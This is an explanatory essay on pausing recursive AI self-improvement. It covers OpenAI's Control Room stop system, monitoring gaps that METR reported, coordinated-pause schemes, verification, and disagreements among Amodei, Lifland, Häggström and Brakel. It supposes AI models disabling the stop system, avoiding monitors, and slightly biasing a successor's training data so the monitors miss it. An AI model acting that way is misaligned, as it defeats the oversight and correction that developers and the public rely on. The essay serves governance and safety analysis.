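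OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the stop. The system connects every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, and it halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output also stops, so a model that disabled it would stop its own output.

At these speeds, a problem could continue for about an hour after the monitors first detect it. That delay hardly matters in a training run that lasts weeks, but an agent that rewrites its memory every five minutes would do so 12 more times in that hour.

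Control Room can also stop reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of new output from the model. Stopping that output wouldn't necessarily stop the pretraining of the model's successor, which can use text that people have already collected. Control Room covers research, but OpenAI's customers may be running agents elsewhere that modify their own memories and tools.

An alarm helps only if it covers the right activity. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used for its internal agents in July, including ways an agent could have avoided it. By mid-August OpenAI had extended its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any other purpose.

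The monitors look for unauthorised access, theft of data, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They are much less likely to catch gradual drift. If a model slightly biased its successor's training data in each round, it might never do anything that looked like a security violation. Developers would still need scheduled tests to find this kind of drift.

### Why one developer's halt may not be enough

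A company that wants to align its own system can halt it even if its rivals don't halt theirs, because its engineers can test a model just as well while a rival keeps training. But the halt won't make the rival's model any safer, and the fear of falling behind limits how long a company will wait. If a repair took a year, a company with a three-month lead would have to let its rivals pass it or resume with the fault still there.

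Anthropic similarly argued in its June essay that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For a joint pause to be credible, developers would also have to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides whether either condition has been met.

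*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed answers to the first two questions. When a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research. Other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work. They would resume only after the model's capabilities had been analysed, precautions were in place and certain safety thresholds were met. This scheme would keep several systems unchanged for as long as a repair took, provided that the tests detected the fault and developers reported it honestly.

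In September 2026 several heads of state called for international management of the risks of frontier AI in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed it in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks of AI alone. He noted that world leaders had called for an international governance institution. Such an institution could decide when a pause should begin and end, but only if governments gave it that authority.

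Brakel urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and keep the limits until researchers knew how to make it safe. That is a better condition for lifting the limits than a fixed date, although somebody would still have to judge when the research was good enough. He also opposed any law that would shield AI companies from liability.

Verification may be the hardest part. Anthropic points out that a training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who cheated could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but needed decades to build the necessary methods and trust.

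To make verification possible, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic has begun doing this, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the industry. Evaluators with this access could check whether a company had really kept a new model out of capability research, which is hard to detect from outside, but they can't check a company that refuses to let them in.

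The other kind relies on hardware that would let inspectors confirm what a data centre is computing. Brakel wants governments to invest in it so that the United States and China could eventually make a deal. The hardware would be most useful for large training runs and would probably not detect an agent's edits to its own instructions.

### Slow down, stop, or automate the research

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and because AI offers great benefits. He also believes developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks an extra year or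 two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

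Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to align a very capable system. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Even the year or two that Amodei hopes for could use up that lead, unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. If Lifland is right that it will take many years, a slowdown in one country can't provide enough time, however well designed.

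Häggström thinks a company should stop even if nobody else does. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he described the proposal as slowing to 50. After the second essay, which included a 14-day wait, he said 85 would have been more accurate.

He objects in particular to Anthropic making longer waits depend on what its competitors do. He argues that a developer on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent this, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's concern that a more reckless company would take the lead is a reason to doubt that the world would gain much time if Anthropic alone stopped. It is a weaker reason to keep the wait at 14 days, because people and older models would still work on the successor during a somewhat longer wait.

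OpenAI's plan relies more on AI to solve the problem. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company says it intends to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. It also favours having laboratories and governments control the pace together. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of the risks of self-improvement and said he hopes for a slowdown.

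Human involvement in a system's self-modification won't halt it unless people can pause the process for as long as a repair takes. If they only approve each round of changes while the process continues, they could have too little time to understand what they are approving.
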